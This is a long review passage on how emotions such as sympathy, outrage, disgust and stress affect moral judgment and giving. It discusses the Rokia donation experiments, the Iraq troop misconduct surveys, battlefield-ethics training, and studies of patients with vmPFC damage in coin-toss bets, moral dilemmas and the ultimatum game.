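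Meier, in *Compassion for all*, looked for the effect on GoFundMe, a crowdfunding site where people browse several projects at once. Projects that seemed to help larger groups raised more money. Meier adjusted for each project's category and description, but a project for a whole village may have more friends and relatives to publicise it than a project for one person, so publicity rather than group size may have attracted the money.

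People also respond to the proportion of a group they can save. Ten deaths in a village of 200 worry them far more than ten deaths in a country of many millions. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, set out four possible causes of the effect, and researchers have since paid particular attention to this one. A single named victim is a group of one, so saving her saves the whole group. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* treats sensitivity to proportions as an error, because knowing about people we can't help shouldn't discourage us from helping those we can. That seems right for a donor who aims to save lives, but it may be wrong for a government that has to decide whether a village can survive losing a twentieth of its people.

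The sense of helping only a tiny part of a problem could also explain the Rokia experiments. Her story may have attracted more money because $2 looks useful to one girl and useless to three million children, regardless of what the donor felt. Small and colleagues thought this could not explain why arithmetic questions reduced the gifts to Rokia, since the questions contained no information about victims. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people gave more towards a house for a needy family when the charity said the family "has been selected" than when it said the family "will be selected". Both appeals were for one family, and neither identified it, so neither the size of the group nor a vivid picture of the victim can explain the difference.

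### Whether the feelings cause the giving

Small and colleagues thought sympathy explained the extra money for Rokia, but their first experiment gives little direct support for this. They asked people how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, whether they felt a moral responsibility to help, and how appropriate it was to give. People who had read about Rokia didn't score significantly higher than people who had read the statistics, even though they gave over twice as much when there was no lesson.

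The researchers instead pointed out that feelings and donations were more strongly correlated in the group that read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39). With about 30 people in each group, differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

Moche and colleagues found that identifying a child changed what people felt but didn't increase what they said they would give. In their fourth study, a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer aroused stronger feelings than a description of a hospital's work, yet people who read the letter offered less money. This suggests that stronger sympathy doesn't reliably produce larger gifts.

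Feeling may matter only in combination with other factors. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* proposes a model that links how well donors can picture the victims, how much good they expect to do and how they feel. An appeal could then strengthen a donor's feelings without persuading her that her money would help. Such studies often use mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. In Kogut and Ritov's study, for example, a single child aroused more distress, and the distress statistically accounted for part of the extra money given. But people who already want to give may also report more distress, or a sense of responsibility may produce both the distress and the giving.

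The better evidence that feelings affect giving comes from changing the order of the questions. Moche and colleagues found that people who rated their feelings before deciding on a donation offered more than people who rated them afterwards. Both groups read the same appeal, so the information about the victims can't explain the difference. Rating their feelings first may have made people consult them, as the affect heuristic would predict. It may also have made people want to act consistently, since it is awkward to report strong compassion and then offer nothing.

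People's attention to their feelings seems to affect how much they give, at least in hypothetical donations. The evidence is much weaker for the more specific claim that a single victim arouses extra sympathy and that this sympathy diverts money from larger groups of victims.

### Outrage and punishment

Anger can affect punishment much as sympathy is supposed to affect giving. In "Moral Heuristics" (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes an "outrage heuristic", the rule that "penalties should be a proportional response to the outrageousness of the act" (quoted in *No Need to Get Emotional?*). People who follow it base the penalty on their outrage instead of working out which penalty would do the most good.

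Outrage can be a poor guide to how large a fine must be to deter wrongdoing. Suppose a firm saves £10,000 each time it dumps waste in a river, and inspectors catch it one time in 20. The fine must exceed £200,000 to make dumping unprofitable. If inspectors caught it every time, any fine above £10,000 would be enough. The dumping is equally outrageous in both cases, so someone who follows her outrage will choose the same fine for both. That fine will be either too low in the first case or far higher than necessary in the second.

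Whether this is an error depends on what punishment is for. Someone who thinks its purpose is to prevent crime should adjust the fine to the chance of detection. A retributivist, who thinks offenders should suffer in proportion to the wrong they did, will say that the chance of detection is irrelevant and that outrage responds to what matters. The heuristic could still mislead a retributivist, for example if an act outrages her because the offender has an unpleasant face. But she hasn't necessarily made a mistake just because the penalty she chooses does little to deter crime.

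Some experimental evidence suggests that anger contributes to punishment. Small and colleagues describe an earlier study by two of them, in which people felt angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one and punished the identified one more. The difference in anger statistically accounted for the difference in punishment. This is stronger evidence than a general observation that angry people punish severely, because the experimenters controlled whether the wrongdoer was identified. But they didn't control the anger itself, and people may report more anger because they have already decided that someone deserves punishment.

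### Disgust, and emotions from elsewhere

Sunstein also describes a "revulsion heuristic", by which people judge a sexual practice immoral because it disgusts them. Some people stand by such a verdict even after running out of reasons for it, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. *No Need to Get Emotional?* takes these cases to show that revulsion can outweigh a person's own best judgment.

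That reading is plausible, but running out of reasons doesn't prove that an emotion produced the verdict. Most people would struggle to explain why it is wrong to break a promise that nobody remembers, and they might still think it wrong without feeling much about it. They may hold a rule they can't defend. To show that disgust is responsible, an experimenter would need to change the disgust while keeping the practice the same.

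Incidental emotion, which is unrelated to the case being judged, seems to offer a way to test whether emotion biases moral judgment. A bad smell in a courtroom has no bearing on whether the defendant behaved badly, so judging the defendant more harshly because of it would be an error on almost any moral theory. Psychologists have claimed that incidental disgust makes moral judgments harsher, and that anger left over from one dispute makes people readier to blame someone in another. The disgust claim is disputed, and the history of the identifiable victim effect is a reason to ask for large samples before accepting either claim.

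The size of any such effect also matters. If disgust moved the average verdict from 5.0 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale, a large experiment could detect it, but it would lead to few additional convictions. A small shift would matter more where many decisions are close to a threshold, as they might be for an official who accepts or refuses hundreds of borderline applications.

The questionnaires in the fourth Rokia experiment also had nothing to do with the decision people were making. If that result is right, doing a few sums roughly halved people's gifts to a hungry child, though the sums gave them no reason to give more or less. An irrelevant influence can therefore work by suppressing feeling as well as by arousing it, and removing emotion from a decision doesn't guarantee that only relevant considerations will remain.

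### The case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom has used such biases in a general argument against empathy, by which he means feeling what someone else feels. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it picks out one person, often someone nearby or similar to us, and leaves out everyone else. It also doesn't scale with the number of people affected, since nobody can share the feelings of a million people at once. Bloom would rather people acted from compassion, guided by reasoning. By compassion he means caring about others and wanting to help them without having to share their pain.

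The failed replications weaken one of the usual supports for Bloom's argument. If a named child doesn't reliably attract more money than a statistic, empathy may draw people towards identifiable victims less strongly than he supposes. The replications don't refute him, because empathy could still favour friends and compatriots even if names and photographs have little effect on how much people give to strangers. His claim that empathy is insensitive to numbers is also compatible with people giving the same amount for one victim as for many.

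A common practical objection to Bloom's advice is that people who set their empathy aside may not replace it with anything better. In the Rokia experiments, those who thought analytically gave less to the girl and no more to anyone else. Moche and colleagues report that in an earlier study of theirs, encouraging people to deliberate about numbers likewise reduced giving to a single victim without increasing giving to many victims. Bloom can answer that neither study trained people to help effectively, and that a few minutes of arithmetic fall well short of compassion guided by reasoning.

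Reasoning can also make people more generous, as Small and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a study by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people decided which patients with AIDS deserved subsidised drugs. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives were less willing to help patients they blamed for catching the disease. Without the distraction, liberals helped these patients as much as the others, while conservatives still helped them less. Deliberation seems to have let the liberals correct a first reaction that conflicted with their principles.

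Other critics of Bloom say that people can learn to extend their empathy to strangers, but empathy seems easier to reduce than to increase. Across many experiments, telling people to stay objective lowers their concern for a person in need, but telling them to imagine how that person feels doesn't reliably raise it above its ordinary level. One explanation is that people who read a sad story already empathise without being asked. These experiments test brief instructions, so they don't show whether years of friendship with people from another group would increase empathy more.

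People who make unusual sacrifices for strangers provide some evidence for combining empathy with reasoning. Those who have donated an organ to a stranger tend to be high in empathy, and effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, tend to reason better than average. In both groups and among ordinary people, empathy and reasoning each predict more effective and impartial giving. These correlations don't show that either one causes such giving, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that empathy generally hinders it.

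A technique called unit asking looks like a simple way to combine them. Fundraisers first ask how much a donor would give to help one child, then how much she would give to help the whole group. In the first study by Moche and colleagues, this raised the average offer for 20 children from $47 to $90, and Lake lists unit asking among the methods that have held up when other researchers tested them. It worked whether or not people saw a photograph of a child, and it didn't increase their emotional reactions to the appeal, which suggests that donors aren't feeling for one child and then using arithmetic to extend their concern to the rest. They may simply find it hard to offer the same amount for 20 children as they just offered for one.

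## What does very strong emotion do to moral judgment?

A donor drawn to one child by sympathy is biased if she gives too little weight to the statistics about other children, and flooded if she can't take in those statistics at all.

Suppose a manager is deciding whether to dismiss an employee who insulted him. When calm, he gives the insult a weight of 4 and her years of good work a weight of 6, so she keeps her job. If anger doubles the weight of the insult to 8, he dismisses her. But he could still change his mind. If he learned that her mother had died that morning and gave this a weight of 5, the total in her favour would be 11, and she would keep her job. If anger instead stops him from weighing anything in her favour, the news won't help. Someone who sees only the dismissal can't tell whether anger made him give the insult too much weight or ignore everything in her favour.

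### Visceral factors

*Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) gives a general account of how strong feelings take over. Loewenstein, an economist who later worked on the Rokia experiments, groups emotions with hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain and drug craving as "visceral factors". Each feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how much a person wants particular things. For example, hunger makes food more attractive, and anger makes aggression more attractive.

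As a feeling such as hunger, pain or craving grows stronger, people lose interest in anything that won't relieve it. Cocaine addicts report that during a binge even sleep, money and the people they love stop mattering. People also favour the present over the future, but only for the thing they crave. A hungry person may choose a small meal now over a better one later, but would probably be as patient as anyone else when choosing between money now and money next month. Loewenstein thinks that strong feelings also make people more selfish, and points out that interrogators can use hunger, pain and lack of sleep to make even strong-willed prisoners betray their friends.

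This last claim fits pain better than anger. A soldier enraged by a friend's death isn't thinking mainly of himself. *Stress on Troops Adds to US Hurdles in Iraq*, a New York Times report (Carey, 2007), quotes Andy Morgan, a psychiatrist who had worked extensively with American troops, as saying that soldiers who feel they have no control soon reach a point where all that matters is "keeping yourself and your buddies alive". Their attention has narrowed to a small group rather than to one person, which is no better for civilians outside that group.

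Loewenstein also describes the gap between what people do and what they think best in mathematical terms. Let v(x, a, t) be the value that a person's behaviour places on an action x, when the related feeling has strength a and the action is a time t away. Let v_d be the value she thinks the action should have, given her own interests. Now take two actions that are both available at once, where the feeling behind the second is stronger (a₂ > a₁):

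If v_d(x₂, a₂, 0) = v_d(x₁, a₁, 0), then v(x₂, a₂, 0) > v(x₁, a₁, 0).

For example, a driver may think that shouting at a cyclist is worth as little to him as hearing the end of a song. If he is furious with the cyclist and only mildly interested in the song, he will shout.

That is still a bias, because the song is still part of the comparison. Loewenstein expects something closer to flooding only when the feeling is extreme. He compares emotion to sleepiness. A slightly sleepy person may sensibly skip a party, and a sleepier one may stay in bed when she had resolved to get up, but a driver who falls asleep at the wheel hasn't decided to do so.

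In some of his examples, strong emotion overrides people's judgment rather than distorting it. People with phobias usually know that the thing they fear is harmless, and Charlie T, a former heroin addict, rushed out to find the drug even though he knew it would be a disaster for him. A soldier who hits a prisoner may likewise know at the time that he is doing wrong. If so, he needs a way to act on his moral view more than he needs a better one.

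Calm people tend to underestimate how much strong emotion would affect them. In a study Loewenstein describes, most of the pregnant women questioned said they wanted to give birth without anaesthesia, and most changed their minds once labour began. Women who had given birth before changed their minds too. If the same is true of anger and fear, people will overrate how well they would behave in a crisis and be too harsh on those who panicked. However, Loewenstein calls his propositions tentative, and most of his evidence concerns people who acted against their own interests rather than their moral views.

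### Stress and the prefrontal cortex

The neuroscientist Amy Arnsten has reviewed research on how acute stress affects the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which helps people keep a goal in mind and resist impulses. In her account, moderate levels of noradrenaline and dopamine there help an alert, unstressed animal keep information in mind. Stress that the animal can't control releases much more of both chemicals, which weakens the connections between prefrontal cells. Older brain regions that handle threats and habits then have more influence over what the animal does.

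This could explain why people forget some considerations before others. An insult or a threat is right in front of them, but they have to keep a promise or a rule of war in mind for it to affect what they do. If stress weakens their ability to do this, they will still notice the insult but forget the rule. However, much of the detailed evidence comes from rats and monkeys performing memory tasks, and moral decisions involve much more than memory.

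### The "amygdala hijack"

The popular explanation of flooding is the "amygdala hijack", a phrase the psychologist Daniel Goleman made famous in the 1990s. It resembles Wallach's "emotional highjackings". The idea draws on the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's research on how rats learn to fear a sound. LeDoux described two routes from the senses to the amygdala, a brain region that responds to threats. The longer route passes through the cortex, which analyses the sound in detail. The other skips the cortex, so it is quicker but carries cruder information. A similar shortcut might make a walker jump back from a curved stick before she sees that it isn't a snake.

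LeDoux later objected to how others had interpreted this work. He argued that the amygdala detects threats and triggers reactions such as freezing or a racing heart, but that the conscious feeling of fear depends on the cortex. On this view, a feeling of fear doesn't cause the walker's jump, so it is misleading to describe the jump as emotion overriding reason.

The fast route also explains little about moral judgment. It might help explain why a guard fires at a sudden movement. But people become angry about a lie or a betrayal only after they understand what someone has said or done, and they need the cortex for that. And a head start of a fraction of a second can't explain why someone stays furious all afternoon.

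### Whether some arousal helps

Loewenstein and Arnsten both think that moderate arousal helps people and extreme arousal harms them. Loewenstein's example is fear, which leads people to take precautions when mild but can make them panic or freeze when intense. Psychologists often call this pattern the Yerkes–Dodson law, after a 1908 study of mice. The research on prefrontal chemistry gives it some support for memory tasks, but for moral judgment it is still only a plausible guess.

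The pattern is also too easy to find after the fact. A defender can say that someone was below the peak if anger improved their judgment, and above it if anger made their judgment worse. A proper test would need at least three levels of arousal and an advance prediction of where the peak lies.

A study of this question would also need a suitable measure of performance. Public Health Post's *How Helpful is Anger when Soldiers Return from Combat?* describes anger as energising and sometimes good for performance, but also links it with risk-taking and unethical conduct. The same amount of anger could help a soldier fight while impairing their judgment about whom to fight.

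### The survey of American troops in Iraq

The best-known figures on anger and misconduct in war come from a military survey, which Ronald Arkin has used to argue for robots on the battlefield. From August to October 2006, the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that about 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, either by hitting or kicking someone or by damaging or destroying Iraqi property when it wasn't necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done this as soldiers with low levels. The increase was similar for soldiers who had experienced heavy combat and for those who showed signs of a mental-health problem.

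Carey breaks down the results by level of anger. Among the angriest troops, 40% said they had insulted or cursed at civilians and 7% said they had hit or kicked one. Among the least angry, the figures were 16% and 1%. The differences are large, though 93% of the angriest group did not report hitting or kicking anyone.

*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives somewhat higher figures for the soldiers alone: 37% had insulted or cursed at non-combatants, 13% had damaged property and 6% had hit or kicked someone. The 13% for property damage is hard to reconcile with the Army's figure of 10% for property damage and hitting or kicking combined, so rather more than a tenth of soldiers may have reported mistreatment. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Fifth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) Assessment*, the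 next year's survey found similar rates and again linked misconduct with anger, so the association is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

Combat could have caused both the anger and the mistreatment, so the link between them doesn't show that anger caused the mistreatment. Soldiers often react to traumatic combat events with anger. Those who see the most combat also tend to spend more time among civilians, which gives them more opportunities to mistreat someone. In a later sample of 421 soldiers, Warner and colleagues found that those who spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base had an average combat score of 19, compared with 8 for the rest.

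In the same sample, soldiers with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of having mistreated non-combatants as soldiers without PTSD. Once Warner and colleagues adjusted for combat and other differences, the odds were the same for both groups. Each extra point of combat exposure was associated with 7% higher odds, so ten extra points would roughly double them. Only 28 soldiers reported mistreatment, so the adjusted figures are imprecise. The analysis also left out anger, which might have remained linked to misconduct after the adjustment.

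In *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) looked at aggression, which is closer to anger. It had a much stronger association with unethical conduct (a coefficient of 0.30) than witnessing atrocities (0.14), fighting (0.13) or PTSD (0.04). But hitting a civilian is itself aggressive, so part of this association may hold almost by definition.

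Even if the soldiers' anger did contribute, the 2006 survey doesn't show whether it flooded them. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and someone who disagrees may insult civilians calmly. The survey also relied on soldiers to remember what they had done, admit it and decide whether it had been necessary. A soldier who is still angry may think it was. To identify flooding, researchers would have to know what a soldier was paying attention to when he struck. Warner and colleagues mention veterans who describe uncontrollable rage after losing a close comrade. These accounts are more direct evidence of flooding than the survey, but they are anecdotes.

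### Personal distress and empathic concern

Sympathy can become overwhelming too. Suppose two sisters visit their dying father. One finds his pain so hard to watch that she leaves after ten minutes. The other is also upset, but she stays and holds his hand. The psychologist Daniel Batson would say the first sister feels personal distress, which is focused on herself, and the second feels empathic concern, which is focused on her father.

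Batson thought that distress and concern lead to different behaviour because they have different aims. A distressed observer wants to feel better, which she can do by helping or by getting away, so she will tend to help when leaving is difficult and to leave when it is easy. A person who feels concern wants the sufferer to be better off, and leaving does not achieve that. Batson's experiments largely fitted this prediction, though critics suggested that people who stay may have selfish motives, such as avoiding guilt. His description of distress also fits Loewenstein's claim that a strong visceral factor crowds out almost every goal except relieving it.

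The developmental psychologist Nancy Eisenberg proposed that sharing someone's emotion leads to concern if a person can keep that emotion manageable, and to personal distress if it overwhelms her. On this account, the sister who left may love her father just as much as the one who stayed. Eisenberg found that children who control their emotions well tend to show more sympathy, which supports the idea, but a secure home might produce both.

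### Reducing flooding without losing concern

If Eisenberg is right, people should be able to reduce their distress and keep their concern. One method is reappraisal, thinking about something differently to feel differently about it. Loewenstein describes experiments in which the psychologist Walter Mischel offered children a better treat if they waited. The children found it harder to wait with a treat in front of them, but they waited longer if they thought of chocolate bars as little brown logs. A photograph of the treat also helped. Loewenstein suggests it reminded them of what they were waiting for without making them hungrier.

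These two methods could affect sympathy differently. A nurse who learns to see her patient as a set of symptoms is doing much the same as the children did with the logs. She may lose her concern along with her distress, since instructions to stay objective also tend to reduce concern. The photograph seems a better model, because it kept the important fact in view. A nurse might do something similar by focusing on what her patient needs next instead of imagining his pain as her own, though an experiment with sweets can't show that this would work.

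Training offers another approach. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq, seven to eight months into a 15-month deployment. Unit leaders held discussions of 60 to 90 minutes around film clips, including a scene from *Platoon* in which enraged soldiers attack villagers. The discussions covered coping with stress and warning signs in a unit, such as cursing, needless destruction and the killing of animals. The researchers compared a survey of 397 soldiers before the training with one of 421 soldiers about three months after it.

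| What soldiers reported | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Met ethical situations they didn't know how to respond to | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

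The drop in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, but the other changes are too large for that to be likely. Warner and colleagues couldn't assign soldiers to the training at random, so something else may have changed in the meantime. Soldiers who had just heard their leaders condemn misconduct may also have been less willing to admit to it. But the second group had seen more of several kinds of combat, which would normally go with more misconduct.

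The training doesn't seem to have worked by improving the soldiers' mental state. The share with signs of depression or PTSD was 18% before the training and 22% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. But far fewer soldiers said afterwards they had been unsure how to respond to an ethical situation. They may have been able to follow a clear rule, discussed in advance with the people they would answer to, even when they were too angry or frightened to work out what to do.

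After the training, more soldiers were willing to report a comrade, and the share who would allow torture to save a soldier's life fell from 39% to 27%. These answers give no sign that the training hardened soldiers towards civilians. But the soldiers may have answered out of obedience rather than concern, and the researchers didn't ask what they felt for the civilians.

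## Do people with blunted emotions judge better?

If anger and fear can impair judgment, we might expect people who feel less of them to judge better. *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) retells a story of Damasio's that supports this idea. A patient with vmPFC damage was driving on a winter road. Other drivers panicked when they reached a patch of ice, braked and skidded. The patient felt no fear, remembered not to brake, and drove on safely.

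Patients like this one, and people with psychopathic traits, are the closest available test of dispassionate judgment, but they are only a rough guide to how a machine built without emotions would judge. This is partly because they still have some emotions. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes blunted feelings combined with irritability and a low tolerance for frustration. A patient might feel no guilt about missing his daughter's wedding and still lose his temper with a waiter. Patients also have trouble imagining the future, sometimes produce false memories without meaning to deceive anyone, and can be inconsistent even about which foods or colours they prefer. Any of these problems, which a machine need not have, could explain an unusual moral verdict.

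Most of the patients also grew up with ordinary emotions. They learned that it is wrong to hurt people, and they kept that knowledge when illness or injury dulled their emotions. People who suffer the damage in early childhood seem to do worse. Schneider and Koenigs describe J.P., who was born with defective frontal lobes. Despite average intelligence, he lied incessantly, stole cars and was expelled from school. In a study by Taber-Thomas and colleagues, people with early damage endorsed worse acts in moral dilemmas than people with adult damage did, including blatantly selfish violence. Emotions may therefore help people learn morality, even if adults can later apply some of it without them. A machine that never had emotions is more like J.P. than the adult patients in this respect, though its designers can give it rules and examples directly.

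### Investing on the toss of a coin

Shiv and colleagues gave each participant $20 and offered 20 rounds of the same bet. In each round, the participant could keep $1 or invest it on a coin toss, losing the dollar on heads and receiving $2.50 on tails. An invested dollar therefore returned $1.25 on average, 25 cents more than keeping it. Someone who invested every time could expect to finish with $25 instead of $20. She would break even with eight wins, and the chance of getting fewer than eight is only about 13%.

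Shiv and colleagues studied 15 patients with damage in one of three brain areas involved in emotion: the orbitofrontal cortex (which overlaps with the vmPFC), the amygdala, or the right insular or somatosensory cortex. They compared these patients with 19 healthy people and seven patients with brain damage elsewhere. Everyone received a gift certificate for the amount they had left at the end.

| Group | Rounds invested | Invested after a loss | Invested after a win | Average final amount |
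|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotional areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| Healthy people | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

The final amounts depend partly on luck, so the share of rounds invested is a better measure of how well people chose. For example, the patients with damage elsewhere invested in about 12 rounds each, which should have left them with about $23, but they finished with $20.07.

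Turning down a favourable bet isn't necessarily a mistake, because some people would rather avoid risk than make more money. But each coin toss is independent, so losing one is no reason to refuse the next. All the groups invested often at first, but only the patients with damage to emotional areas kept doing so. The others seem to have let irrelevant losses put them off, which was a mistake if they wanted to leave with as much money as possible.

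Shiv and colleagues attribute the difference to emotion, but they didn't measure what anyone felt during the game. The patients might have liked taking risks. That would have helped them in the coin game, and it would fit their earlier poor results in the Iowa card game, where a taste for risk hurts players. Several studies have found more risk-taking after vmPFC damage, but Schneider and Koenigs also describe one in which patients were unusually keen to take a sure gain over a gamble. That finding is hard to reconcile with the coin result, although the bets were different.

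Sanjay Manohar and colleagues later reported that people with vmPFC damage made less biased decisions, according to PsyPost's *Study suggests that prefrontal cortex damage can have a paradoxical effect*. Like Shiv's group, they had to compare patients with other people, because nobody can predict who will have a brain bleed and test them beforehand.

The coin game also limited the harm that boldness could do, since players could lose no more than $1 at a time and the odds were always good. EVR had no such limit on his losses when he put his savings into a bad business. Shiv himself told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that people with this kind of damage typically lose their jobs and their friends.

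### Harming one person to save others

Anyone who wants money can agree on the best strategy for the coin game, but moral dilemmas have no agreed answers. An experiment can therefore show only that patients judge dilemmas differently from other people, not whether they judge better.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients who had suffered vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain as adults, and compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with brain damage elsewhere. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would carry out a proposed action.

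Eighteen of the scenarios had nothing to do with morality. Another 11 were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The remaining 21 were "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. A separate group of healthy people rated the actions in the personal dilemmas as more emotional, with an average of 5.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the impersonal ones.

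The three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral scenarios and the impersonal dilemmas. They differed on the 13 personal dilemmas on which healthy people disagreed with one another. In one, the choice was whether to smother your own baby to save a number of people. The vmPFC patients' odds of saying yes to these 13 were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of the other patients. If 20% of healthy people would accept an act (odds of one to four), for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the patients would accept it.

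Every vmPFC patient said no in the other eight personal dilemmas, including one about abandoning a baby to avoid looking after it. Healthy people had found these actions just as emotional as those in the other 13, so the patients evidently didn't need a normal emotional reaction to reject them. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, such as not harming others and saving as many people as possible. Refusing to abandon the baby breaks neither rule. Smothering a baby to save more people breaks the first rule but follows the second, and a patient who isn't horrified by the act has less reason to reject it. This fits Joshua Greene's theory that emotional intuitions compete with deliberate reasoning in such cases.

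Brain scans can show that emotional areas are active while people judge, but the activity might be a result of the judgment. The patients had their brain damage before they read the dilemmas, so their answers are better evidence that emotion influences judgment. Skin responses also suggest that it does. Moretto and colleagues found that vmPFC patients sweated less than other people before accepting a harm. Among healthy people, those with stronger skin responses were less willing to accept it, according to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*. By contrast, *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed more arousal than healthy people and accepted fewer sacrifices.

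Koenigs and colleagues tested only six patients, though, and the difference from healthy people on the 13 dilemmas was barely significant. Other teams have since found the same pattern in patients with vmPFC damage, so it is probably not due to chance.

It is less clear that the patients were weighing lives more carefully than other people. They are also unusually lenient about failed attempts at harm. Suppose a man cuts the brake cable on a rival's bicycle, but the rival takes the bus that day. Most people condemn him anyway, while patients with vmPFC damage tend to be more forgiving because nobody was hurt. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* links this leniency to their answers in the dilemmas, proposing that patients neglect anything removed from what they currently perceive, including other people's intentions. On this account,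 they accept a sacrifice because they overlook part of the case. A consequentialist may approve of their answer about the bridge, but should still worry about their leniency toward the man who cut the cable, because he may try again.

### Turning down unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, found that patients with vmPFC damage rejected the most unfair offers ($3, $2 or $1 out of $10) more often than other people did.

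A player who wants only money should accept any offer, because even $1 is better than nothing. Koenigs and Tranel call the patients' choices irrational by that standard. But healthy people reject about half of all offers below 30% of the total, and researchers usually conclude that they care about fairness as well as money. Someone who gives up $1 to stop a greedy stranger from getting $9 may be doing what she wants. She can't be building a reputation, as Frank's angry customer could, because the players are anonymous and meet only once.

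*Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* offers some support for the view that rejecting an unequal split is an impulse. People with better cognitive control, measured partly by how well they could hold back a response, accepted more of these splits and so earned more. But self-control doesn't always lead to the better choice, since an employee may also need a lot of it to keep quiet about her manager's fraud.

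Rejection is harder to defend on utilitarian grounds, since it destroys $10 that two people could have shared. The patients therefore look more utilitarian than most people in the dilemmas and less so in the ultimatum game. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to the damage, which leaves the patients without the concern for a stranger that the dilemmas call for and with poor control of the anger that an insulting offer provokes. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that the experiments also differ because the ultimatum players won or lost real money, while the dilemmas were hypothetical.

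In *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino tested the anger explanation with seven vmPFC patients, six patients with other brain damage and 14 healthy people. Each played three versions of the game with €10 at stake. In the standard version, an offer appeared on a screen and players collected their winnings later. The vmPFC patients again rejected more unfair offers than the others. In the second version, players also received an envelope with the cash they would keep if they accepted, and the vmPFC patients accepted about as often as everyone else.

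If anger had caused the rejections, the envelope should have made little difference, because the offers were just as unfair. The patients also reported no more anger than other players, and unfair offers raised skin responses in healthy people but not in the patients. Moretti and colleagues think vmPFC damage makes money seem less valuable when it is abstract or delayed, so patients have less reason to accept an unfair offer.

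In the third version, a computer generated the offers at random. Healthy people accepted more of these, presumably because there was nobody to punish. The patients rejected as many as they had from a person, even though they rated the lowest offers as less unfair when they came from the computer.

These results make the argument about rationality easier to settle, at least for the patients. Turning down €2 on principle may or may not make sense, but the principle can't depend on whether the €2 is on a screen or in an envelope. It also doesn't make much sense to reject an offer generated at random, since there is no one to punish. A healthy person who rejects an unfair offer from another person but accepts the same offer from a computer is easier to defend. Her indignation responds to how someone has treated her, which is arguably what indignation is for.

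Two other games test how people treat a partner who must accept whatever they give. Schneider and Koenigs report that vmPFC patients gave anonymous partners less money when free to choose the amount, and were less likely to repay a partner who had trusted them with money. This is what we would expect from Frank's account of guilt. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* describes an attempt to measure guilt in six patients, using a formal model of choice with separate terms for guilt and envy.

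### Psychopathic traits and the greater good

Psychopathy combines shallow emotions and a lack of empathy with impulsive, irresponsible behaviour. The effects of vmPFC damage resemble it closely enough that neurologists in the 1970s called them "pseudopsychopathy". Several studies have found that people with more psychopathic traits are also more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, which raises the question of whether they do so out of concern for the people saved.

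In the first study of *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015), 194 Americans judged four personal dilemmas, including the one about the bridge, and filled in questionnaires about psychopathy and empathy. They also rated how acceptable it was to break ordinary rules at work, as when an underpaid executive padded his expenses by about $3,000 a year.

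People who accepted more sacrifices tended to score higher on psychopathy (a correlation of 0.29) and to be more lenient about misconduct at work (0.25). Concern for the greater good can't easily explain the leniency, since padding an expense account doesn't save anyone's life. But Kahane and colleagues recognised that a sincere utilitarian could regard many conventional rules as unimportant, including rules about property. So they also asked about matters on which a utilitarian should be stricter than other people, such as how much of an unexpected bonus to give to a charity for people in poor countries.

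People who were more willing to accept sacrifices did not show greater impartial concern. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a later paper from the same research programme, lists some of the measures of this concern: willingness to give to people in poor countries, refusal to favour compatriots over distant strangers, and identification with humanity as a whole. Each was either unrelated to accepting sacrifices or associated with accepting fewer. The paper contrasts psychopathy with the traits of people who have given a kidney to a stranger, who tend to be high in empathy and unusually good at recognising fear in a face.

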